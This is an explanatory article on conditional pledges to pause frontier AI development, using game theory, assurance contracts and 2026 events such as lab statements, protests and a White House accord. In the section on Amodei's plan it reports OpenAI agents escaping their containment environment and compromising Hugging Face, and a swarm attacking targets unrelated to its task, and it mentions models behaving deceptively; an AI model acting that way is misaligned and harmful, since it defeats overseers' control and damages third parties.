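# Conditional pledges to pause AI: assurance contracts and "we will if you will" commitments between states

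## What a conditional pause pledge is

A conditional pause pledge is a promise by a state or a company to stop or limit the training of more capable frontier AI models (the most advanced general-purpose systems) if enough others make or keep the same promise. Until then, the party that made the pledge is not bound by it and may continue training. The everyday version is "we will if you will". Economists study a similar arrangement called an assurance contract, which binds the people who sign it only if enough of them do. Treaties that take effect only after a set number of ratifications work in a similar way.

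People propose such pledges in response to the complaint that whoever goes first will fall behind competitors. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group that wants a global halt, concedes that nobody can expect a country or company to give up its competitive advantage for long while others keep training. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies made much the same point about "pacing", which means slowing development and not necessarily halting it. Their joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. These people already favour restraint, so persuading them of its merits would not remove the obstacle. Game theory describes that obstacle fairly exactly.

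### Why a state may want a pause and still not pause alone

If a pause does make an AI catastrophe less likely, the safety it brings is a public good. By the standard definition, one person's use of a public good leaves no less of it for others, and nobody can be excluded from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives national defence as an example. A state that pauses cannot withhold the added safety from rivals that keep racing, so they can free-ride, benefiting from others' restraint without restraining themselves. Most textbook free-rider problems concern a payment of some kind, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes cases where people contribute by holding back, as in limiting pollution. A pause belongs with those cases.

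To illustrate the difficulty, suppose ten states can each race or pause. A state that pauses loses 4 units of revenue, military advantage or whatever else it cares about, and gives each of the ten states, itself included, 1 unit of safety. If *m* states pause, each of them gets a net payoff of *m* − 4, and each racing state gets *m*.

| States that pause | Each pausing state gets | Each racing state gets |
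|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 6 | – |

All ten governments prefer a full pause, which gives each of them 6, to a full race, which gives each of them 0. Now suppose that *k* of the nine other governments pause. The remaining government gets *k* if it races and *k* + 1 − 4, or *k* − 3, if it pauses, so racing is better by 3 whatever *k* is. A government that pauses alone gets −3, and one that races while the other nine pause gets 9. Each government that races gains 3 and takes 1 from each of the other nine. If all ten reason this way, they will all race, and each will get 0 instead of 6.

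This is a ten-player prisoner's dilemma. In the two-player original, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player could gain by changing only its own move. In the ten-state example, the only Nash equilibrium is the full race. The full pause isn't one because any state could leave it and get 9 instead of 6.

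In the assurance game, also known as the stag hunt or trust dilemma, each state prefers to pause if the others pause and to race if the others race, so the full pause and the full race are both equilibria. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a two-player version for AI, with payoffs of 5 for each side if neither races, 3 for a side that races alone, 0 for the side it leaves behind, and between 0 and 3 for each if both race. A lone racer gets less than it would under mutual restraint because winning the race is itself dangerous. No state is therefore tempted to cheat on a mutual pause, though states may still race, but only out of fear that the others will.

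Public discussion tends to conflate the two games. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, from July 2026, describes the classic prisoner's dilemma as a situation in which a joint slowdown could reduce the danger from AI, but a company or government that eased off by itself might lose the race. Both conditions also hold in an assurance game. The games differ in whether a state would want to pause once all the others had, and the article does not settle which applies.

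The nature of the good sometimes determines whether states face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. *How insurance affects altruistic provision in threshold public goods games* describes a threshold public goods game as one in which everyone receives the good if total contributions reach a set level, and contributors lose what they put in if the total falls short. (An assurance contract removes that loss, and a refund bonus would even pay the signers of a failed contract.) Suppose that in the ten-state example, every state received 10 units of safety if all ten paused, and nothing otherwise. A full pause would still leave each state with 6, but a lone defector would get 0 instead of 9, so the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game.

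*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains that if large emitters know that warming beyond a certain threshold means catastrophe, each has a selfish reason to cut emissions once it is confident that enough others will. The same article reports Barrett and Dannenberg's finding that uncertainty about where the threshold lies turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. In the laboratory experiments that *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews, groups that knew the threshold stayed on the safe side of it. Groups that did not know it mostly failed to, though they still cooperated more than groups with no threshold at all. Nobody knows at what level of capability people would lose control of an AI system, so AI looks more like the uncertain case.

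Two models from 2026 cover which game applies at each level of danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. It measures the harm from losing control relative to the value of winning the race safely, and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When both states consider this harm small, the only stable outcome is a race. This region includes the prisoner's dilemma, and it dominates when the two states are nearly level. When they consider the harm greater, they are in an assurance game, and when they consider it greater still, both pause without needing a promise from the other. In another region, the leader prefers to pause and the laggard takes the opportunity to race. All these results depend on the harm as governments perceive it, and Roussel and colleagues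 think the room for a moratorium looks limited at present, though growing.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found the same progression for two profit-maximizing firms. Each firm chooses how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and when it is high, only pacing is. Pacing includes outright pauses, in which the leader stops until safety or its rival catches up. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and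 China.

The ten-state example is therefore the hard case, not a forecast. It is probably too hard in one respect, because it fixes the cost of pausing at 4 however many others pause. Much of the real cost is the fear of falling behind, which should shrink as rivals pause. If the cost fell below 1 once nine states had paused, the tenth would want to pause too.

### The five parts of a pledge

A workable conditional pause pledge has five parts: the action promised, the condition that activates it, the evidence that shows the condition has been met, the consequences of breaking the promise, and the terms on which the promise ends. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme for companies that has all five. When one developer's model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses, the others learn of it and pause too, and nobody resumes until the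 problem has an adequate remedy.

Anyone proposing a pause has to specify which activities stop. Under Alaga and Schuett's proposal, developers would stop training and fine-tuning the model that failed and others like it, stop deploying them, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research. They leave it to others to decide how similar a model must be. They also note that capabilities could jump when the pause ends if developers may keep improving their algorithms on small models during it.

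The activation condition is the full rule for when a pledge becomes binding. In a pledge between states, it would list who must sign or comply and by when. The threshold is the number or share of parties it requires. In coordinated pausing, the trigger is a model failing a set of evaluations. Alaga and Schuett want the bar for a pause to be high because pausing is so intrusive, but low enough that a dangerous model would still trigger one. They do not propose a level.

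A condition can be met without anyone being able to show it, so the parties also have to choose what evidence to rely on. Each developer could test its own models, or a single auditor could test everyone's and notify the other developers. Alaga and Schuett expect attempts to game whatever arrangement the parties choose. A developer might train its model to pass the tests, a laggard might welcome a pause as a chance to catch up, and a leader might trigger one dishonestly to hold its rivals back. States could likewise rely on signed agreements or on inspections of data centres.

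The four versions of the scheme differ most in the penalty for breaking the promise. In the voluntary version, the penalty is bad publicity. In a contract among developers it is a contractual penalty, in a contract with a shared auditor it depends on what the auditor can detect and enforce, and under legislation it is a regulator's fine. The size of the penalty matters because, as Alaga and Schuett admit, a developer can always break the contract and accept the penalty. In the ten-state example, a state that leaves a full pause gains 3, so it would still gain by leaving if the penalty were 2, but a penalty of more than 3 makes staying the better choice.

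Finally, a pledge sets the terms on which it ends. Under coordinated pausing, work resumes when the model meets a safety standard, which might reasonably be stricter than the one it failed. Depending on the version, each developer decides for itself when that has happened, or the group, the auditor or a regulator decides. Pledges between states would also need other exits. A lapse clause ends or suspends the obligations automatically when a stated event occurs, such as another party's defection, and a withdrawal clause lets a party choose to leave, usually after notice.

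### Participation conditions and risk conditions

The phrase "conditional pause" has two meanings. One is a pause with a participation condition, which depends on what other parties do: "we will pause if nine others pause." The other is a pause with a risk condition, which depends on what AI systems can do: "we will pause if models become this dangerous." The main condition in most well-known proposals, including coordinated pausing, is a risk condition.

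If-then commitments are the clearest example. As Holden Karnofsky describes them in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), a developer commits to having certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delaying its work if they are not ready. In his example, the capability, or "tripwire", is being able to coach a malicious novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. A developer that cannot stop people from extracting such advice or stealing the model should not deploy or even store it, which in practice probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear. By 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had similar frameworks. OpenAI's ruled out further development of any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards.

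Conditional pledges are attractive partly because people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can sign the same text. But someone has to write down the condition and then act on it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, lists conditions for a pause that a cautious person would have chosen in 2020. It argues that models have since met, or nearly met, those conditions, for example by behaving in ways that look deceptive, and that companies should therefore pause now. The list was made with hindsight, but the post is a fair warning that developers can keep going after a sign of danger appears if nobody agreed beforehand to treat it as a reason to stop.

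Varying the amount of safety in the ten-state example shows how risk conditions and participation conditions relate. Suppose each pause gives every state *b* units instead of 1, and a state that pauses still loses 4. If *b* is below 0.4, even a full pause leaves every state worse off. If *b* is above 4, a state gains by pausing alone. Between 0.4 and 4, every state would gain from a full pause, but none has reason to begin one. As the danger rises, so does *b*. A state can sensibly make a risk condition its only condition if the trigger is set so high that *b* would be above 4 by the time it is reached. If the trigger could be reached while *b* is between 0.4 and 4, the state also needs a participation condition, which makes its pause depend on what the others do. Companies are in the same position. Alaga and Schuett observe that developers might accept a shared auditor's power to halt them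 only if their main competitors took part.

A treaty can contain both conditions, and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty comes close. The nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory introduced the idea in a TIME article, *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*. Countries including at least the United States and China would agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping control. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) develops the idea further. Government AI safety institutes would audit models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and if the institutes found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that development paused. The failed audit is a risk condition. The requirement that the United States and China take part is not yet a full participation condition, because the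 paper presents it only as something the treaty needs to be effective. Drafters would still have to turn it into a clause under which the treaty binds nobody until both have joined.

Putting participation first lets governments sign while the pause is still hypothetical and demands little of them. The risk condition then determines when they must pause. The drawback is that the pledge depends on governments recognizing when that condition has been met. A reader who commented on the TIME proposal asked whether it meant racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop there, and Scholefield and colleagues themselves quote the UK institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Having two conditions also means that the pause begins only once both are met, and a reluctant government can dispute either one.

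What others do can also determine when a pause ends, rather than when it starts. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a plan in which one company pauses first and resumes training if others do not follow. Irving denies that a promise to pause if others do is simply easier to get from a company than a pause, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do.

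### Incentives or publicity

Statements of willingness to slow AI development are no longer rare. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that in September 2026 the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another. The effect of such statements is much less clear.

Suppose all ten states in the example sign a pledge that binds only if all ten sign. If there is no penalty for breaking it, each state faces the same choice as before, 6 for pausing or 9 for dropping out while the others pause. The signatures were then cheap talk, meaning statements that can be made and broken without penalty. If the penalty is greater than 3, each state will keep its word once the pledge is in force. This also changes the decision to sign, because a state that refuses can no longer get 9 while the others pause. It gets 0, since nobody pauses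 without its signature, and it gets 6 if it signs along with the rest.

A pledge without penalties could still help in an assurance game, where states decline to pause only because they doubt one another, and a public promise may be enough to settle that doubt. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, saying it "helps establish common knowledge" that AI developers may need ways to coordinate. But common knowledge will not restrain a state that would rather have the payoff of 9. The question for any conditional pledge is therefore whether it changes what a state has reason to do once the others have paused, or only makes public what the state already intended.

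## Conditional pause pledges in AI so far

By December 2026, protesters had asked the leading AI companies for something close to a standard conditional pause pledge, and several company leaders had said they wanted development to slow. The companies mostly promised audits and outside inspectors. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, came close to the protesters' demand in January 2026, when he said he would back a pause if every company and country joined. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a three-step plan for slowing down but opposes a pause.

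| Statement | Action | Condition | Evidence | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Stop competing with a rival and help it | A safety-conscious rival is close to succeeding first | Left to later agreements | A pledge to yield, not to pause |
| Hassabis at Davos, January 2026 | Back a pause | Every company and country joins | Open | A preference |
| Stop the AI Race marches, March and July 2026 | Pause frontier development | Every other major lab credibly does the same | "Credibly", undefined | A demand for a conditional pledge |
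| Amodei's first step, September 2026 | Admit outside evaluators | None | The evaluators' reports | A unilateral pledge, not to pause |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Controls, audits and board oversight | None reported | Internal and external audits | A joint pledge, not to pause |
| Amodei's second essay, November 2026 | Stop | Anthropic decides that AI cannot be built safely | Anthropic's own judgement | A loose promise with a risk condition |
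| OpenAI's proposal, November 2026 | Stay within agreed limits until safeguards are adequate | Labs agree on the limits | A measure of text prediction | An invitation to negotiate |

Penalties and terms for ending a pause, the other two parts of a workable pledge, hardly come up in any of these.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

The oldest and most drastic of these statements is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and it feared that the late stages of AGI development could become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore committed to stop competing with any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements but gave "a better-than-even chance of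 success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

This was a real conditional promise, but frontier development would have continued because the rival would have kept building, and faster with OpenAI's help. The condition depended on the character and progress of a single competitor, not on whether anyone else made the same promise, so it was not a participation condition. Someone would have had to decide whether that competitor was safety-conscious and whether its chance of success had passed one half. The clause didn't specify who would decide, so presumably OpenAI would have judged its own rival, and a company can usually find some reason to doubt a rival's values. In the same Charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

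The idea behind the clause was better than its wording. If every lab had adopted the clause and kept to it, the others would have joined the first lab to come close to AGI, and that single project, with no competitors, could have stopped to check its work. This would have eliminated the last stage of the race, which was the stage OpenAI feared. The earlier stages might have become worse, though, because whichever lab was ahead when the clause took effect would also have gained the help of all the others.

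Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer step aside in this way, because its newly published principles did not repeat the promise. Earlier that month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic that makes people do crazy things. He proposed sharing the technology broadly so that no one has the ring. That is hard to reconcile with a clause under which the leading labs might have pooled their work in one project. The clause carried no penalty, so OpenAI could move away from it just by publishing new principles.

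### What the protesters asked for

In his answer, given at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Hassabis said what he would support, but he did not promise that Google DeepMind would stop training. His condition has the highest possible threshold, since one unwilling government or company would be enough to leave it unmet. His answer shows that he prefers a universal pause to a universal race, but not whether he would still want his own company to pause once all the others had.

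Campaigners have sought firmer commitments. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people at a march in London on 28 February 2026, from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta. The marchers wanted chief executives to support a pause publicly, as a first step towards binding international regulation. A chief executive could have met this demand with a statement much like Hassabis's.

The Stop the AI Race marches in San Francisco demanded that the chief executive of every major AI lab publicly commit to pausing frontier model development if every other major lab in the world "credibly does the same." Robin Sloan, a novelist who joined one of the marches, recorded this as their only demand. Sloan joined because the demand was simple, and thought it rare for a protest movement to have an objective that somebody could conceivably meet. Nearly 200 people walked past the offices of Anthropic,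 OpenAI and xAI on 22 March, according to Coinlive's *San Francisco Streets Become A Stage For AI Opposition* (2026). A second march, on 11 July, stopped at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The pledge looked achievable because a chief executive who made it would give up nothing immediately. The company would keep training until its last major rival joined the pledge, and would never have to stop if that rival never joined. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a similar arrangement for individual researchers, who would step away from capability work for some months if enough of their peers pledged to do the same.

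But the one-sentence demand leaves most of the pledge's terms undefined. Nobody has settled which labs are "major", and each company added to the list is another that can prevent the pause by staying out. The only provision for inspection is the word "credibly". "Does the same" could mean making the same promise, in which case the pause begins once the last chief executive has made it. It could also mean actually pausing, in which case every company may wait for the others to stop first, and none will.

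The organizer, Michael Trazzi, worded the condition differently when he announced the July march. He expected about 200 people from 13 groups to ask the chief executives to stop developing more powerful models if every other major AI company "(and China)" did the same. Under the wording that Sloan recorded, the companies could meet the condition by themselves, since the major Chinese labs are companies too. If "China" means the Chinese state, they could not meet it without the Chinese government, and an American chief executive could make the promise while confident of never having to keep it.

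None of the best-known statements by chief executives contains the promise the marchers wanted. Hassabis stated a suitable condition but offered only his support. In July, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios, which is an opinion about what should happen rather than a promise. Amodei has made several commitments, but none to pause if other labs do.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

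Company leaders' language changed over the summer of 2026. OpenAI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in response. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, then wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer."

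OpenAI's partial pause shows that a lab can stop some of its work alone after an accident, contrary to the claim that no lab ever can. But it can't make its competitors stop too, which is why the labs wanted Washington's help. According to Fortune (2026), in July they wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

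*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He considered current models informative enough that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

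His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require the same of them.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
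3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and with due regard to the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Only the first step is a pledge by Anthropic, and the company could carry it out without slowing down. Amodei calls it the key step for verifying any pacing commitments, but nobody had yet made such commitments. The second and third steps do involve slowing down, but they are recommendations to companies and governments jointly. Anthropic could have made a conditional pledge there by naming a limit on its rate of progress and promising to observe it once a list of rivals accepted the same limit. The rivals would then have known exactly what they could get by agreeing.

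Pacing also differs from a pause. Amodei wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress," only that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models while outsiders confirm that they have. He also wanted developers to keep their commercial advantage and the United States to keep its lead in AI. Keeping that lead limits how much the democracies can do by themselves. If American labs were nine months ahead of Chinese ones, a nine-month delay that left China out would erase the lead, and Amodei would presumably want to stop well short of that. Any longer delay depends on the third step, which he regards as uncertain.

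The biggest labs were also stating a preference when they endorsed a slower pace that month, in the statements Berkowitz described. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan* that Musk, who runs xAI, had a different plan, in which rival companies would test one another's models before release. Rivals have the expertise and a strong motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them. Such tests could help show whether a lab was keeping a promise about safety, but they would do little to enforce a limit on training, because the lab would already have trained the model.

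### A pause "infeasible and undesirable"

In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that he believes people can build it safely.

The two adjectives need different replies. A conditional pledge suits people who think a pause would be good but don't expect others to join, because they give up nothing if the others stay out. It gives no reason to sign to someone who would refuse a pause even if everybody joined. Amodei's first reason is largely about infeasibility, and it would be much weaker against a pledge that bound nobody until China was verifiably taking part. His other two reasons would still apply. In the ten-state example, someone who holds them firmly believes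 that each state's pause gives every state less than 0.4 units of safety, so a full pause would leave all ten worse off. The dispute between Amodei and the marchers is therefore partly about how dangerous AI is, which a participation condition can't settle.

Yet in the same sentence he made a promise of his own. If Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, he wrote, "we would stop." This promise has a risk condition but no participation condition, so Anthropic would stop even if everyone else went on. In that respect it goes further than what the marchers asked for. But the only trigger is a change of mind at the company, which outsiders cannot observe or prove. The promise sets no test or date and names no judge, so it is hard to see how anyone could show that Anthropic had broken it.

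Amodei would prefer legislation. His outline covers risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing frontier development. A statute binds every company in its jurisdiction at the same time, so American labs would no longer need to wait for one another. It would not bind Chinese labs, for which he still relies on diplomacy and continued export controls.

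Amodei also has a theory of why a company should act first, which he calls the "race to the top." When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits who join because of it tell the firms they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says that after a few such conversations, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

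If he is right about recruitment, the recruits a lab attracts by adopting good practices partly make up for the burden of adopting them. In the ten-state example, a practice whose burden on its adopter was less than 1 unit after subtracting the recruitment benefits would be worth adopting alone, so it could spread without a conditional pledge. Using outside evaluators could plausibly meet that condition, but this is much less plausible for a pause, because a lab that stops training gives up the new models that attract its customers and, very likely, many of its recruits.

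### How governments answered

The Trump administration replied, roughly, that the labs should act on their own. David Sacks, the president's top adviser on AI, challenged them to slow down voluntarily. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he held the developers responsible for safety and said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told the companies that the government could not absolve them of responsibility. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, had made a similar point about the employees' letter in July, saying, "It is their company. They could just stop," according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

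Telling each lab that it is free to pause doesn't answer the labs' complaint, because it does nothing to reduce the disadvantage of pausing alone. But the challenge is still awkward for them, because a lab that means what it says about wanting everyone to slow down could promise to do so as soon as its rivals do, without waiting for the US government to act. Competition law might complicate a formal agreement, and perhaps even a set of matching public promises, but a lab could at least say that this was the only obstacle.

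China rejected the calls for pacing, as many people in the industry had expected. In the same article that quoted Sinofsky, the economist Christian Catalini had asked of the employees' letter, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" One answer is to make the pledge conditional on China's participation, so that the American labs would not slow down until China joined. But if China's refusal is final, the pledge never takes effect.

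The two governments did agree on something smaller. Around a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei applauded these steps in his second essay. A hotline doesn't limit either side's training, but it could support a later pledge. Although each government would have to trust the other to report accidents, prompt reports would help it judge whether a risk condition had been met.

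On 29 September President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term that Trump prefers for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, listed the signers as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The two-page text asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

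- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

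As Mascellino describes the accord, it includes neither a pause nor a requirement that other companies take part. Six firms made parallel promises on the same afternoon, and no firm's duties depend on another's. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the signers committed to them whether or not that happens. Signing together may still have reassured any company that was willing to accept outside audits and held back only because it doubted its rivals.

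The accord is strongest on evidence and weakest on penalties, and it created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves." Even the evidence may be weaker than it looks, because Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company deciding whether to pause would want to know that its rivals' auditors had checked the right things, and it could hardly be sure of that if each rival had chosen what its auditors would check. Two weeks before the signing, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, argued in the Council on Foreign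 Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* that voluntary commitments by the labs were only a start and that security would require enforceable standards and independent oversight.

*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also reported the launch of Team Human, a public movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down. Such an agreement would need to include the foreign governments and companies that had no part in the accord.

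### Limits that the labs might share

At the end of November, Altman and Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a lab should pass each one only after showing that its safeguards were adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). Pachocki suggested using perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text, as the measure. Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

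This proposal has more of the parts of a pledge than the September statements did. It includes an action, holding development at the limit, and a way to resume, showing adequate safeguards. But it proposes an agreement and does not commit OpenAI to hold at a given level once named rivals have accepted the same level. To make it a conditional pledge, OpenAI would have to give a numerical limit and name the rivals.

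Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to collaborate and published Anthropic's own perplexity figures, so rivals can now compare the two companies on the proposed scale. But he did not accept the scale itself. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that a lab could easily game it. He also expected a perplexity limit to push labs towards more reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. A lab could then keep its perplexity steady, and so within the agreed limit, while making its models more capable.

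## How assurance contracts work, and what changes when states sign them

An assurance contract is a promise that binds the people who sign it only if enough of them sign by a closing date. If too few sign, nobody owes anything. Crowdfunding sites work this way when they take backers' money only if a project reaches its target. OpenAI's proposal for shared limits gives a rival nothing to sign, whereas an assurance contract for a pause might commit governments to stop training models above a certain size if seven of them sign by a given day. Whether that changes what a government has reason to do depends mostly on how many signatures the contract requires.

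### Wasted effort and free-riding

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, introduces the idea with the example of a town that must raise a dike to six feet before the river floods; a lower dike is useless. If everyone helps, each resident gets 900. A resident who stays home while the others build gets 950, and one who builds alone gets −100. Residents therefore have two reasons to stay home: the fear of working for nothing and the temptation to let others do the work. Tabarrok takes this distinction from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher David Schmidtz.

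Fear that others won't take part can be enough to prevent cooperation, as in an assurance game. Even residents who would never knowingly free-ride will stay at home if they expect their neighbours to.

Now the mayor announces that work will start only if enough people come to the town hall to finish the dike. Turning up no longer risks anything, so the −100 becomes 0. But the 950 is unchanged, so a resident who cares only about the payoff will still leave the work to others. Tabarrok thinks this announcement would help people who are altruistic or fear their neighbours' censure. To persuade the rest, the mayor has to say that work will start only if everyone in town agrees to help.

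### When seven states are enough

In the original ten-state example, each pause adds a little safety, so there is no threshold like the six-foot mark. Suppose instead that every state gains 10 if at least seven states pause, and nothing if fewer do. Each state that pauses still loses 4. A contract commits its signers to pause if at least seven states sign. Assume for now that signers keep their word and that no state pauses outside the contract.

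| Other states that pause or sign | Pause with no contract | Sign the contract | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 7 to 9 | 6 | 6 | 10 |

The contract changes only one payoff, from −4 to 0. A government that expects exactly six others to sign should sign, because it gains 6 by doing so. If it expects seven or more to sign, it should stay out, because it will get the safety anyway and save the 4. The incentive to free-ride therefore remains, and it grows as the treaty looks more popular.

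In *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) analysed games of this kind, in which each person makes either a fixed contribution or none. They found that having exactly the efficient number of contributors is an equilibrium, with or without a refund. In the example, that means seven states pausing. None of the seven wants to leave, because its payoff would drop from 6 to 0, and none of the other three wants to join. But there are 120 ways to pick the seven, and every government would rather be one of the three that don't pause.

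They also found that a refund keeps every equilibrium in which nobody randomizes and can add others in which the pause fails. Without a contract, the example has only one failed equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, and in it nobody pauses. With a contract, any group of five or fewer signers is also stable, because one more signature wouldn't bring about a pause and a signer would gain nothing by withdrawing. The refund protects signers from loss if the pause fails, but it doesn't necessarily make failure unlikely.

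The contract looks better if governments can't work out in advance which seven should sign. Suppose each signs with the same probability, independently of the others. Signing and staying out are then equally attractive when that probability is about 68 percent, and the contract takes effect about 59 percent of the time. Without the contract, racing is better than pausing however likely the others are to pause, so no government pauses. The contract makes this difference just by removing the risk of pausing in vain. But Palfrey and Rosenthal also found that random equilibria like this one disappear as the number of players grows large.

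*Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) gives a more hopeful result for a model in which people contribute any amount they like towards a streetlight and get a full refund if the total falls short. Suppose the light costs 1 and two neighbours each value it at 0.6. If both offer nothing, neither gains by changing their offer, since neither would pay the whole cost alone. But neither can gain by offering 0.6 or more, so each can expect the other to offer less than 0.6. Any offer of 0.4 or below is then pointless, because the total would fall short. Once both neighbours reason this way, they build the light. The paper proves that, for a single streetlight, every equilibrium that survives this sort of reasoning is efficient.

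Bagnoli and Lipman's proof assumes that all the neighbours know what the light is worth to one another, and governments know much less about how their rivals value a pause. The proof also assumes that the good is provided either in full or not at all. Suppose a first streetlight costs 1 and is worth 1 to each of two neighbours, and a second costs a further 1.3 and is worth 0.7 to each. Both are worth building, but whichever neighbour pays more of the 2.3 could cut that payment by 1. The remaining 1.3 would still cover the first light, so that neighbour would save 1, lose a light worth 0.7, and end up 0.3 better off. Bagnoli and Lipman solve this by collecting for one light at a time and stopping permanently if a round fails.

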